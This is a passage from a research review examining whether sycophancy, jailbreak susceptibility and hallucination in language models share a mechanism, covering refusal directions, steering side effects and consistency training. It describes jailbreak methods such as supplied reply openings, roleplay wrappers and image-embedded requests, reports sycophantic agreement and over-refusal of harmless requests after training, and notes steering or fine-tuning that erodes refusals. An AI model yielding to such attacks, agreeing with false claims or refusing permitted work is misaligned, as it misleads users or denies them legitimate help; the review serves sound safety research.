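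In other respects, the layer patterns differ. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the direction for agreeing with a user who is wrong with the direction for agreeing with one who is right. The cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.99 in early layers but below 0.2 in the middle ones, where the model begins to distinguish true claims from false ones. Chua and colleagues found that harm recognition and refusal were most similar around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and diverged from about layer 20. The first comparison concerns when the model detects an error, and the second when recognition separates from the decision, so they may describe different stages of a similar process.

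The evidence that a model recognizes the problem is arguably stronger for jailbreaks than for sycophancy, because steering a model along the harmfulness direction changes its answers to questions about harm. When a sycophantic model agrees with a user that Sydney is Australia's capital, it may detect that Sydney is wrong without ever retrieving Canberra, so it is less clear what the user's opinion overrides.

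The failures also differ in honesty, because only the sycophantic model has to contradict what it registers.

In some jailbreaks, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. Gupta and colleagues tested a counterpart to this, in which an invented earlier answer is attributed to the model. Both exploit a model's tendency to stay consistent with words attributed to it. That tendency may link some jailbreaks to some errors, but it may have little to do with pleasing the user, since invented answers and users' suggestions didn't share one internal direction.

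No published study seems to have measured whether the same model recognizes both falsehood and harm, and whether it then goes ahead anyway. Sun and colleagues come close. They studied sycophancy and failed refusals in the same models, but they compared good and bad replies without separately measuring what the models recognized before they began to reply.

*Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) covers only social pressure. In Llama-3.1-8B, pressure from one user and pressure from a group moved the activations in similar directions, and aggressive pressure moved them further than mild pressure. The paper concludes that a common property of the input overrides the model's knowledge. The similar directions don't establish that, because both kinds of prompt also contain other people's opinions, which the neutral prompts don't. A follow-up could test whether persuasion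 jailbreaks move activations the same way and disguised requests don't.

### Why changing one behavior can change another

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) developed a method that could test the link between refusal and sycophancy more directly. They represent each behavior by a plane instead of a single direction. To find the plane for a category of refusal, they run each request twice, once telling the model to comply and once telling it to follow safety policies strictly. They subtract one run's activations from the other's and keep the two directions along which these differences vary most.

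The overlap between two planes depends on their principal angles. The first, *θ*₁, is the smallest angle between any line in one plane and any line in the other. The second, *θ*₂, is the smallest angle among lines perpendicular to the first pair. The overlap is then

(cos² *θ*₁ + cos² *θ*₂) / 2,

which is 0 for perpendicular planes and 1 for identical ones. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise 60° apart have an overlap of (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625.

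Before measuring overlap, the researchers removed the directions most closely related to the choice between refusing and complying. Otherwise, two categories might look alike only because both end in the same decision. Removing these directions lowered the average overlap in Llama-3-8B from 0.83 to 0.67 but slightly raised it in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, so a shared decision doesn't inflate the overlap in every model.

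To measure side effects, they remove one category's plane from the activations and record the change in

log *P*(refuse) − log *P*(comply)

on requests from another category. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the plane for requests that violate platform policies lowered this margin by 6.71 on requests about violence and other dangers. Removing the plane for dangerous requests lowered the margin on policy violations by only 0.21. The overlap between the planes is 0.22 whichever comes first, so overlap can't explain the difference.

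Sharma and colleagues explain it by how closely each plane aligns with the decision. As a simplified example with single directions instead of planes, suppose the refusal score is the first entry of the activation, and requests of both kinds have the activation (5, 0). Behavior A lies along (1, 0) and behavior B along (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is 0.36. Removing A leaves (0, 0) and lowers the score by 5, while removing B leaves (3.2, −2.4) and lowers it by 1.8. A has the larger effect because it lies along the direction that determines the decision.

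This explanation fits some of the results better than others. In Gemma, the plane for policy violations is at 49° and 85° to the decision plane, and the plane for dangerous requests is at 57° and 72°. These angles are too similar to account for effects that differ by a factor of about 30. The plane for deceptive requests is further from the decision plane, at 75° and 88°, yet removing it lowered every margin by about 7. In some larger models, planes further from the decision plane tended to have stronger effects. The effect must also depend on how active each plane is on a given request.

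The study's main results only compare categories of refusal with one another, although the abstract mentions refusal, jailbreaks and sycophancy together, which could suggest that the study found links between them. The jailbreak data consist of harmful requests in eight categories, and the appendix on sycophancy compares agreement about geography, history, mathematics, science and matters of opinion.

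The same asymmetry appears within sycophancy. In Llama-3-8B, removing the plane for mathematics lowered the margin for agreeing with opinions by 5.66, while removing the plane for opinions lowered the margin for mathematics by 1.36. In this case the asymmetry is consistent with alignment with the decision, because the mathematics plane is much closer to the decision than the opinions plane is. Across three models, mathematics and science overlapped by 0.56 to 0.84, while opinions overlapped less with the factual topics.

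None of these experiments tests whether removing a sycophancy plane changes refusal, or whether removing a refusal plane changes sycophancy. The researchers already have both sets of planes for the same three models, so these tests would need little new work. Both would be necessary because one effect could be larger than the other.

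## Does reducing hallucination make a model easier or harder to jailbreak?

Weakening one behavior in a model can weaken another, so a fix for hallucination might also affect refusals. Studies of this have reached opposite results. Mahmoud and colleagues steered a Llama model toward truth and found that it carried out more harmful requests. *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that methods for reducing hallucination made two vision-language models much harder to jailbreak.

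The over-compliance explanation predicts what Jin and colleagues found. The Llama result would be evidence against that explanation only if the steering made the model hallucinate less, and the evidence that it did is weak.

### Steering toward truth

Mahmoud and colleagues first tested two existing methods that edit a model's activations while it writes. Inference-time intervention (ITI) finds attention heads linked to truthful answers and strengthens their truthful signal. TruthX trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs activations, to find a direction for truth, then moves the activations along it. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both methods raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular myths, but also raised attack success on AdvBench and StrongREJECT, two collections of harmful requests. Most of these requests are undisguised, so the increase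 means the model had become less likely to refuse openly harmful requests.

The researchers also report AdvBench attack success rates of 26.0%, 8.9% and 20.6% for three Llama 2 chat models with ITI. They give no rates for the same models without ITI, so we can't tell whether ITI made attacks more or less successful.

They then looked for a single hallucination direction. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to give false answers to TruthfulQA questions, using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. They added a matrix *ba*ᵀ to the output matrix of an MLP block, which changes the block's output from *W*down *z* to

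*W*down *z* + *b*(*a·z*).

Whatever values training gives *a* and *b*, the addition can only push the residual stream along the line *b*. Steering along this line should produce more false answers in one direction and fewer in the other.

| Steering strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, toward false answers | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
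| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1, toward truth | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2, toward truth | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3, toward truth | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4, toward truth | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5, toward truth | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At a strength of 2, both changes were small. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points, about one standard error for 800 questions, and the model fulfilled about seven more of the 500 AdvBench requests. The trade-off became clear only at a strength of 3 or more, where refusals fell much faster than accuracy improved. Between strengths 2 and 4, accuracy rose by 7.4 points and attack success on AdvBench rose by 66.5 points.

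### Did the steering damage the model?

Steering this strong might simply break the model. Two of the replies that Mahmoud and colleagues print begin "I'm't excited" and "I'm'd be happy", which look like a refusal mixed with a friendly opening. The researchers didn't measure coherence or general ability under steering, or steer along random directions for comparison.

The rise in accuracy may be only weak evidence against damage, because the 14.4% baseline is suspiciously low. The same model scores 34.8% on the standard single-answer version of TruthfulQA elsewhere in the paper, so the scoring here must be different. If each question offered two options, as in the paper's experiments on attention heads, random guessing would score 50%, and damage alone could raise accuracy by making the answers more random.

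Still, damage is probably not the whole explanation. The printed replies open oddly but are mostly fluent after that, and they do address the harmful request. A badly broken model would produce nonsense, which the safety classifier might well label safe.

The steering may instead have made the model more willing to answer anything. In the paper's main illustration, the ordinary model refuses a question about race and crime, while the model steered to be truthful gives crime rates for six groups and attributes them to the FBI. All six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, so they are almost certainly made up.

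If this example is typical, steering "toward truth" made the model reject more myths but also confabulate more. TruthfulQA, which tests myths, wouldn't detect the confabulation. The over-compliance theory predicts both more confabulation and weaker refusals, so the result that looks like the strongest evidence against it could support it. Asking the model about many invented names could establish this, which one example can't do.

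The attack success figures are also questionable, because the paper lists a harmless answer among its successful attacks. When asked for a tutorial on starting a fire and making it spread "quickly and safely", the model with ITI wrote a guide to lighting a campfire.

### Do the same heads support false answers and refusals?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to overlap between hallucination heads and refusal heads, two groups of attention heads. They count a head as a hallucination head if switching it off lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer more than that of the right one. They find refusal heads the same way, using a refusal and a harmful reply as the two answers.

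They report a "notable overlap" between the two sets but don't say how many heads it contains or how many would be expected by chance. In both tasks, the model had to choose between options A and B and reply with one letter. Heads that help the model read the options or produce a letter could therefore rank highly in both tasks without having anything to do with truth or harm.

The choice of prompts is another problem. The researchers looked for refusal heads using 157 harmful requests that the steered model had already fulfilled, then found that steering suppressed those heads. But they had selected these prompts because steering overcame the refusal, so we would expect whatever supports refusal to be weaker on them.

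To test causation, the researchers changed the activations of the top 20 overlapping heads in the unsteered model, and attack success rose. This is fair evidence that the heads help the model refuse, but the researchers also strengthened non-refusal heads, which may account for some of the rise. They don't report whether the change made the model more truthful, as the overlap predicts, so the test supports only the part of the explanation about refusal.

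### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

The proposed fix is to find features specific to refusal and stop further training from changing them. Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split the output of the overlapping heads into features, then selected those linked to refusal but not to hallucination. At each training step, they removed the part of the weight update that lay along these features, much as Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from activations.

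They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on commonsense questions, once with harmless data only and once with 10% harmful examples mixed in. Each cell lists attack success on AdvBench first and on StrongREJECT second.

| Model and data | Ordinary LoRA training | Random features protected | Refusal features protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmless | 2.9%, 1.0% | 3.1%, 0.6% | 0.6%, 0.0% |
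| Llama, 10% harmful | 55.2%, 57.5% | 40.0%, 23.0% | 4.0%, 1.9% |
| Qwen, harmless | 0.6%, 3.2% | 0.6%, 7.0% | 0.0%, 1.6% |
| Qwen, 10% harmful | 14.0%, 30.0% | 12.9%, 34.8% | 0.0%, 3.5% |

This is the best-controlled part of the paper. Protecting refusal features worked far better than protecting random ones when the data contained harmful examples, and it cost little. Llama's average score on seven reasoning and language tasks was 75.1% with the fix and 76.4% with ordinary LoRA training. (The paper also claims a 19-point gain over full fine-tuning. But its seven scores for full fine-tuning average 68.7%, not the 56.2% it reports, so the gain is about six points.)

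However, the fix doesn't address the trade-off that Mahmoud and colleagues began with. They applied it to training on commonsense questions, not to ITI, TruthX or their own truth direction. After harmless training, Llama scored 36.5% on TruthfulQA, compared with 34.8% for the original model, a difference of about one standard error. The experiment shows that a model can learn a new task without losing its refusals, but not that it can become much more truthful without losing them.

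### The opposite result in vision-language models

Jin and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two older open models. They compared two methods for reducing hallucination, OPERA and VCD, with two prompts designed to prevent jailbreaks, Goal Prioritization and AdaShield. OPERA and VCD change how the model chooses its words so that it relies more on the relevant parts of its input. The table gives the share of correct answers on HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading pictures, and the success rate of FigStep, an attack that writes a harmful request into a picture as text.

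| Method | LLaVA-1.5: correct | LLaVA-1.5: attack success | MiniGPT-4: correct | MiniGPT-4: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 82.2% | 15.2% | 74.8% |
| OPERA (hallucination) | 42.8% | 34.8% | 41.2% | 27.4% |
| VCD (hallucination) | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.2% | 25.2% |
| Goal Prioritization (jailbreaks) | 32.4% | 36.4% | 30.4% | 28.6% |
| AdaShield (jailbreaks) | 30.2% | 27.8% | 28.6% | 23.6% |

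Every method reduced both hallucinations and jailbreaks, and VCD prevented more jailbreaks than Goal Prioritization, which is designed to prevent them. Results were similar on a second set of picture questions and a second attack. The effects are large and in the direction that over-compliance predicts.

However, the jailbreak-defense prompts may have improved the answers for reasons unrelated to safety. Goal Prioritization tells the model to write out its thoughts before replying, and AdaShield tells it to examine the image carefully. Either instruction could help a model judge which of two lines is longer.

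Similarly, the hallucination methods may have blocked the attack without affecting refusals. The harmful request is in the picture, so a model that sticks more closely to the picture might describe the text instead of acting on it. A text-only request would test this, but both of Jin and colleagues' attacks depend on images.

They also didn't include harmless versions of the attack prompts, which would have shown whether the model was refusing regardless of content. The correctness scores are a partial check, since a model that refused everything could hardly have doubled its correct answers. But a model might still answer questions about lines and shapes while refusing any picture that contains written instructions, even if they are harmless.

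In these hallucinations, the model misjudges evidence it has been given, such as a line in a picture. They therefore also differ from confabulations in the narrow sense, where a model invents something it has no evidence for, such as a footballer's career.

### Two propositions about a common cause

Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that the two failures are linked. For jailbreaks, they define a loss that falls as a chosen harmful reply becomes more likely. For hallucination, they define a loss based on where the model directs its attention:

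*L* = −log *A*ₜ + *λ* Σ log *A*ⱼ.

*A*ₜ is the share of attention that goes to a chosen target token, the *A*ⱼ are the other tokens' shares, and *λ* sets how much those shares matter. One proposition is that the two losses approach the same value as the model's attention concentrates on its targets. The other is that their gradients, which an optimizer uses to change the input, point in similar directions.

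The proposition about losses requires *λ* to approach zero, but the one about gradients requires *λ* to be much larger than 1. No single version of the hallucination loss meets both conditions, so the propositions can't be combined into one account of hallucination.

The proof about losses also seems to be circular. It sets the difference between the two losses to zero and solves for the attention shares that would make this true. Without that step, the losses needn't meet. Suppose the target token has a score of *s* before the model converts scores into probabilities, and every other token's score shrinks to zero, as the proposition assumes. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the jailbreak loss for one token approaches

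log(1 + (*V* − 1)e⁻ˢ).

For *V* = 32,000 and *s* = 10, this is about 0.90, while the hallucination loss approaches 0. The two converge only if *s* also grows without limit. But then the loss for any reply, including the correct answer "Canberra", would approach 0 as the model became certain of it.

The proposition about gradients is true in a sense that proves little. Both losses depend on the input through the same attention layer, so their gradients contain a common factor. This would be true of any two goals that depend on that layer, even goals that can require opposite changes, such as making "Canberra" more likely and making "Sydney" more likely.

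To test the propositions, Jin and colleagues switched off the image input and optimized both losses on 50 commonsense questions for 80 steps. Both losses fell, but that is what an optimizer is supposed to do. The cosine similarity between the gradients was above 0.93, but it was already that high at *λ* = 0.1, where the proposition doesn't apply.

Jin and colleagues needed a third goal for comparison, such as making the model answer correctly. If its gradient were as similar to the jailbreak gradient as the hallucination gradient is, the similarity would have nothing to do with failure. Their hallucination loss also rewards attention to a particular token regardless of truth, which could just as easily help the model answer correctly.

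### Other side effects of steering

Steering that has nothing to do with truth can also weaken refusals. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to comply more with harmless requests or to reply in JSON. Both raised the average success of attacks. They argue that steering makes a model less likely to open with a refusal, and that the model then tends to continue as it began. They also cite earlier work in which even steering in random directions broke a model's safeguards.

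The garbled openings in Llama's steered replies fit this explanation well. If a preference for JSON can weaken refusals, we can't infer from weaker refusals alone that truth and refusal share a mechanism.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *SteeringSafety*. They used five methods to steer Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B against hallucination, and measured refusals and many other behaviors. In their standard setup, they rejected any steering that changed the model's next-word predictions on harmless instructions too much, a safeguard that Mahmoud and colleagues lacked. When steering reduced hallucination, it generally had few side effects.

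That may be the most typical result, but it offers limited reassurance. Steering barely reduced invented facts in Gemma and Qwen, so there was little change to cause side effects. Attack success was also below 5% before steering, so the experiment could hardly have detected whether reducing hallucination made the models harder to jailbreak.

Llama was an exception, ending up partly jailbroken when it was steered without the safeguard and only on prompts that resembled the hallucination data. This steering aimed to reduce contradictions between the model's answer and a passage in the prompt. In about a fifth of the test questions, the passage contained false facts and the model had to answer from it anyway. Siu and colleagues count going along with such a passage as avoiding hallucination, whereas Gao and colleagues count it as over-compliance in their H-neuron tests. So the apparent conflict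 between truth and safety may come at least partly from steering the model to accept what the prompt says.

### Does similarity to the refusal direction predict the sign?

Steering along any direction that isn't perpendicular to the refusal direction also changes the refusal signal. The effect on jailbreaks should therefore depend on the angle between the two directions, whatever behavior the steering was meant to control.

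Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, using nine behaviors, including hallucination and sycophancy, in six models. For each steering vector, they measured its cosine similarity to the refusal direction and how much attack success changed per unit of steering. With an attack that tells the model how to begin its reply, the correlation between these two measures was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the models. In Qwen2.5-7B, each additional 0.1 of similarity corresponded to attack success falling by about 12.5 more points per unit of steering. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation was 0.15 for this attack but strongly negative for another attack and for plain requests.

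Sycophancy vectors pointed away from refusal, and steering toward sycophancy generally raised attack success. Both findings fit the over-compliance explanation, as do some stranger results. Steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights made models harder to jailbreak, but it also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. The vector seems to have made the models more reluctant to comply in general rather than better at recognizing harm.

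A vector's similarity to the refusal direction helps predict its effect on attack success but explains only a small part of that effect. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from each vector, the average effect fell by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. Most of the effect must come from something else, such as other directions that also control refusal.

Their check for damage is doubtful too. For each of the four Qwen models, TriviaQA accuracy was identical to one decimal place under every kind of steering they list. If the steering changed the models' answers at all, we would expect at least small differences, so it may not have been active in that test.

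### Steering during training

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained models on replies full of hallucinations while adding a hallucination vector to the activations, then removed the vector after training. This should stop the weights from learning the trait. Suppose matching the training replies requires 5 units along the vector and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training has to add 4 units through the weights. If the researchers supply 3 of them, the weights need to add only 1, and the model ends up at 2 instead of 5 once the vector is removed.

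| Model | Attack success without steering | Attack success with the strongest steering | Replies still rated as hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The last column gives the paper's score for how strongly replies showed the trait. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed, so damage to the model is unlikely to explain the result. The effect has the opposite sign to the one in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, even though both studies used 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and a direction meant to represent hallucination.

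But Llama became much harder to jailbreak while still hallucinating almost all the time, so the drop in attack success can't be a result of the model becoming truthful. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on hallucinated replies weakened refusals, and that the steering prevented much of this. The same Llama model had an attack success rate of 8% after training on sycophantic replies, compared with 61% after training on hallucinated ones.

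That difference suggests that learning to make things up can also teach a model to comply with harmful requests, as over-compliance predicts. However, the study doesn't include training on ordinary replies of similar length and style, so we can't tell whether the hallucinations weakened the refusals or something else about the data did, such as answering every question at length.

### Why the results differ

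The studies changed different things and called different things truth:

| Study | What changed | What counted as truth | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Activations while the model replied | Rejecting popular myths | Rose |
| Jin and colleagues | Word choice or the prompt | Correct answers about pictures | Fell |
| Siu and colleagues | Activations while the model replied | Sticking to a passage, or correct facts | Mostly changed little |
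| Tang and colleagues | Activations during training on hallucinated replies | A lower hallucination rating | Fell |

One plausible explanation is that some fixes make a model assert more and others make it withhold more. A model often has to contradict a myth confidently to do well on TruthfulQA, but it has to abstain to avoid confabulating about an invented footballer. Since abstention and refusal partly share a signal, a fix that encourages abstention should make jailbreaks harder, while one that encourages assertion might make them easier. The H-neuron results fit this pattern, because suppressing neurons linked to confident false answers slightly reduced harmful compliance.

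As a simplified example, let the first entry of a vector represent refusal and the second represent accuracy. A direction learned from myths might be (−0.3, 1), and one learned from unanswerable questions (0.3, 1). Steering along either would improve accuracy by the same amount, but the myth direction would reduce refusal while the other would increase it. Whether reducing hallucination helps or harms safety would then depend on the direction used, even within one model.

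This explanation doesn't cover every method. OPERA and VCD made the vision-language models more accurate without obviously teaching them to abstain, so their effect on jailbreaks probably has more to do with how the models process images.

### What would settle the sign

A good test would start with a model that fulfils perhaps 40% of harmful requests under attack, so the rate could clearly rise or fall. Researchers would find one truth direction from popular myths and another from questions about invented names. Before steering, they would measure the angle between each one and the refusal direction. Mahmoud and colleagues had a hallucination direction and a refusal direction for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but they don't report the angle between them.

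The researchers would then steer along each truth direction just strongly enough to prevent the same share of false answers, and compare this with steering along random directions of the same length. They would need to count abstentions separately from correct answers, test harmless requests, and measure coherence.

Finally, they would remove the refusal component from each truth direction and steer again. If the model still gave fewer false answers but attack success returned to normal, the link between hallucination and jailbreaking would be a side effect of how the researchers found the direction. If removing the component also brought the confabulations back, the two failures would depend on a common signal. Refusal can involve several directions, so the researchers would have to remove all the ones they could find. Otherwise, the two failures might seem linked only because a refusal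 direction remained.

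## Does training against one failure reduce the others?

Steering affects a model only while it is applied. Training changes the weights, so it could teach a model a more general habit of resisting pressure. If over-compliance causes all three failures, training a model against one should also reduce the others.

There is little good evidence that training against one failure reduces the others. One training method can reduce both sycophancy and jailbreaks, but researchers usually apply it to each separately. Only one study seems to have used it against one of these failures and then measured the other, and some of that study's key figures conflict. Studies of this method also haven't directly tested confabulation.

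### Training a model to ignore additions

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt with misleading additions as it would to the plain prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions of it at Google DeepMind. Both versions use pairs of prompts like these:

| Failure | Clean prompt | Wrapped prompt | Reply to the clean prompt |
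|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Is Australia's capital Sydney or Canberra? | "I think it's Sydney, but what do you think?", then the same question | Canberra |
| Jailbreak | A plain request for instructions for making a drug | The same request, with orders to play a boastful expert who never declines | A refusal |

Output training first records the model's reply to the clean prompt, *y*. It then trains the model to give that reply to the wrapped prompt, by minimizing

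*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens of *y*).

Suppose the model answers "Canberra" to the clean prompt but gives that answer a probability of 20% when the user suggests Sydney. If "Canberra" is a single token, the loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. Raising the probability to 90% lowers the loss to 0.11. The training target is the model's own answer to the clean prompt, so nobody has to write the right answer.

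Activation training compares residual streams instead of replies. It minimizes the average of

‖*h*(wrapped) − *h*₀(clean)‖²,

where *h*₀ comes from the model before training and stays fixed. The average covers every layer, but only the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share, which here are the question. If one token's activation is (2, 1) without the user's opinion and (2, 4) with it, that token contributes 9. Reducing this number makes the model process the question more as if the user had given no opinion.

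To check that this could work, Irpan and colleagues first copied activations from the clean prompt into the wrapped one, without any training. Gemma 2 2B then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying activations at a single layer raised the figure to only 65%, which suggests that the user's opinion affects the answer through many layers.

Each cell in the table gives the figure before training, after output training and after activation training. The last two columns describe models trained against jailbreaks, and the harmless requests in the last column resemble jailbreaks.

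| Model | Avoids the user's wrong answer | Attack success, ClearHarm | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4%, 80.0%, 82.4% | 71.3%, 3.5%, 13.5% | 93.3%, 90.5%, 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8%, 79.5%, 80.1% | 76.4%, 11.0%, 56.3% | 97.1%, 89.4%, 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0%, 89.2%, 86.7% | 67.8%, 2.9%, 52.2% | 98.1%, 73.1%, 95.2% |

Both versions reduced both failures in the two Gemma models, and output training was especially effective against jailbreaks. In Gemini, however, output training also made the model decline about a quarter of the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues chose the training settings partly to maximize safety, and some milder settings caused fewer of these refusals. They expect that adding examples of harmless requests would also reduce them.

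### Why one method doesn't imply one defect

Irpan and colleagues used separate training data for each failure. They don't report whether the models trained against sycophancy became harder to jailbreak, or whether those trained against jailbreaks became less sycophantic. Their results therefore show that the same method can reduce each failure when given data for that failure. This is much weaker evidence of a shared defect than finding that training against one failure also reduced the other.

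The method works on both failures because researchers can describe each as a case where adding something to the prompt makes a good reply worse. Many unrelated errors fit that description. For example, a model might solve a word problem correctly until someone adds an irrelevant number, and the same training could probably help with that.

Activation training was about as good as output training against sycophancy but much worse against jailbreaks, particularly in Gemma 3 27B. This might mean the two failures work differently inside the model. But the difference could also come from the training method, because some jailbreaks put text after the harmful request, which leaves little shared text at the end of the prompt for activation training to use.

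### Training on one failure and testing on another

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, ran the direct test on Gemma 3 27B. They trained it against one problem at a time and then measured four:

- Sycophancy is the increase in how often the model chooses a wrong answer when the prompt favors it, as a share of the increase before training.
- Jailbreaks are the attack success rate on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests.
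- Frustration is how distressed the model's replies sound, on a scale from 0 to 10, as a user rejects its answers 20 times in a row.
- Supplied openings are the increase in harmful compliance when an attacker writes the start of the model's reply.

Lower is better in every column. For sycophancy they used a new version of the training that matches the activity of MLP neurons, and for the other two, output training.

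| Trained against | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks | Frustration | Supplied openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

In the clearest result, training against sycophancy nearly eliminated it but left jailbreaks almost unchanged. The jailbreak rate fell from about 0.49 to 0.47 on 100 prompts, which is well within the noise because the standard error is about 0.05. If one signal caused both failures and the training had weakened it, jailbreaks should have fallen too. The training may instead have taught the model something narrower, such as ignoring suggested answers to multiple-choice questions.

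Supplied openings, which are also a kind of jailbreak, became less effective. That is some evidence for a link, though training against jailbreaks and frustration had a similar effect. Perhaps almost any further training of this sort would have made the model less likely to continue an opening someone else wrote.

Training against jailbreaks reportedly cut sycophancy by more than half but did not reduce jailbreak susceptibility, with attack success going from 0.49 to 0.51. The drop in sycophancy therefore can't have come from fixing the model's weakness to jailbreaks.

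Irpan and colleagues had used output training on the same model and cut attack success on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%. They had between 830 and 1,330 training examples per model, whereas Gautam and colleagues started from 164 suitable requests for Gemma 3 27B and trained only a small addition to the weights. The comparison isn't exact because the attacks also differed, but Gautam and colleagues' training may have been too weak.

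Gautam and colleagues also developed a better candidate, a version of consistency training that matches where each attention head attends. On Gemma 3 27B, it lowered attack success on ClearHarm from 0.49 to 0.24. Testing that model for sycophancy would show whether training that reduces jailbreaks also reduces sycophancy. *Two more methods for consistency training and some new ways*, a post by Gautam, Shah and colleagues about the work, says they picked the strongest training for each problem, but they clearly didn't for jailbreaks in this model.

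The sycophancy figures may also be wrong. According to the appendix, the MLP version lowered the bias toward suggested answers from 0.267 to 0.039. That is 15% of the original bias, so the table should give about 0.15, but it gives 0.04, which looks like the raw rate instead of the ratio. If the 0.42 for jailbreak training is also a raw rate, that training made the model more sycophantic, raising the bias from 0.267 to 0.42.

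The text describes the 0.42 as a reduction from 1.00, so it may well be a ratio. If so, output training on jailbreaks reduced sycophancy more than output training on sycophancy itself, which left 66% of the bias. That is possible but surprising enough that someone should repeat the test before anyone relies on the result.

### The figure of 0.87

Frustration training appears to have raised the success rate of jailbreak attacks on the model from 0.49 to 0.87. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the training taught the model to stay calm and keep engaging, which helps when a user keeps rejecting its answers but is dangerous when a request is harmful.

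However, their appendix reports the same two numbers as refusal rates, for the same model, training and set of requests. If the appendix is right, attack success fell from 51% to 13%. Shah's *gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion* also describes the numbers as refusals and counts them as a success. The appendix is probably correct, because it compares six versions of the model and discusses the rise in refusals in detail. The main table seems to have a refusal rate in a column of attack success rates.

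The corrected result fits a common defect better, but it has other explanations. Gautam and colleagues trained another copy of the model on ordinary instructions, without trying to make it consistent, and it refused 65% of the harmful requests. So 16 of the 38 points came with training unrelated to frustration or pressure. They also didn't test harmless requests that look harmful, so some of the remaining 22 points might come from the consistency-trained model refusing more requests of every kind. It can't be refusing nearly everything, though, because its score on a test of ordinary conversations fell only from 9.48 to 9.10 out of 10.

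Frustration training transferred even less to sycophancy. It raised resistance to suggested answers from 65% to about 71%, but ordinary instruction training raised it to 74%, partly because the model learned to give its answer in a readable format. On another sycophancy test, agreement with users rose slightly after both kinds of training, from 91% to about 94%.

This experiment did not measure transfer where it was most likely. A user who keeps telling the model "that's not right, try again" applies almost the same pressure that makes models drop correct answers such as Canberra. Shah shows one case where the trained model still gave the right answer to a puzzle after 13 rejections, but the researchers scored the tone of the replies, not how often the model abandoned a correct answer. Their sycophancy tests used other kinds of pressure, and models may handle a bare objection differently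 from a suggested answer.

### Do the failures need the same correction?

Gautam and colleagues conclude that training against one failure reduces another when both need the same correction, and worsens it when they need opposite ones. This makes sense in principle, since a model that learns to stick to its first judgment should resist both a user who insists on Sydney and a roleplay that asks for something harmful. But their main example of training making the other failure worse is the 0.87 figure, which probably shows the opposite.

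The idea also doesn't explain why training against jailbreaks might reduce sycophancy while training against sycophancy doesn't reduce jailbreaks. If two failures need the same correction, training against either one should reduce the other. The researchers used different versions of the training in the two cases, which might account for the difference, but then the effect depends on the version as well as the failure.

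There is good evidence that the training method affects jailbreak susceptibility. When Gautam and colleagues trained against frustration by matching activations, attention or MLP activity, refusals of harmful requests fell from 49% to between 34% and 39%. Matching outputs had the opposite effect on refusals, even though the aim was the same and the data came from the same conversations. We therefore can't predict how training will affect jailbreaks just from knowing which failure it targeted.

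It would help to know what correction each method makes. In the smaller Gemma 3 4B, training against sycophancy with the three internal methods shifted the activations in similar directions (cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79). Output training shifted them in an unrelated direction, but it barely reduced sycophancy in that model (from 0.436 to 0.418). Its direction may therefore not represent a correction at all, so the difference may not mean that sycophancy has more than one possible correction.

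Shah proposes a more general explanation, in which different kinds of pressure all push a model away from its usual assistant persona, and consistency training helps it hold that persona. The corrected refusal figure fits this well, but other results don't. When biographical facts about figures such as Hitler came after a question, the frustration-trained model took on the figure's persona much more readily, and its average alignment score fell from 77.8 to 48.0 out of 100. When the facts came before the question, the score rose from 52.6 to 62.5. A general ability to hold a persona shouldn't depend so heavily on where the facts appear.

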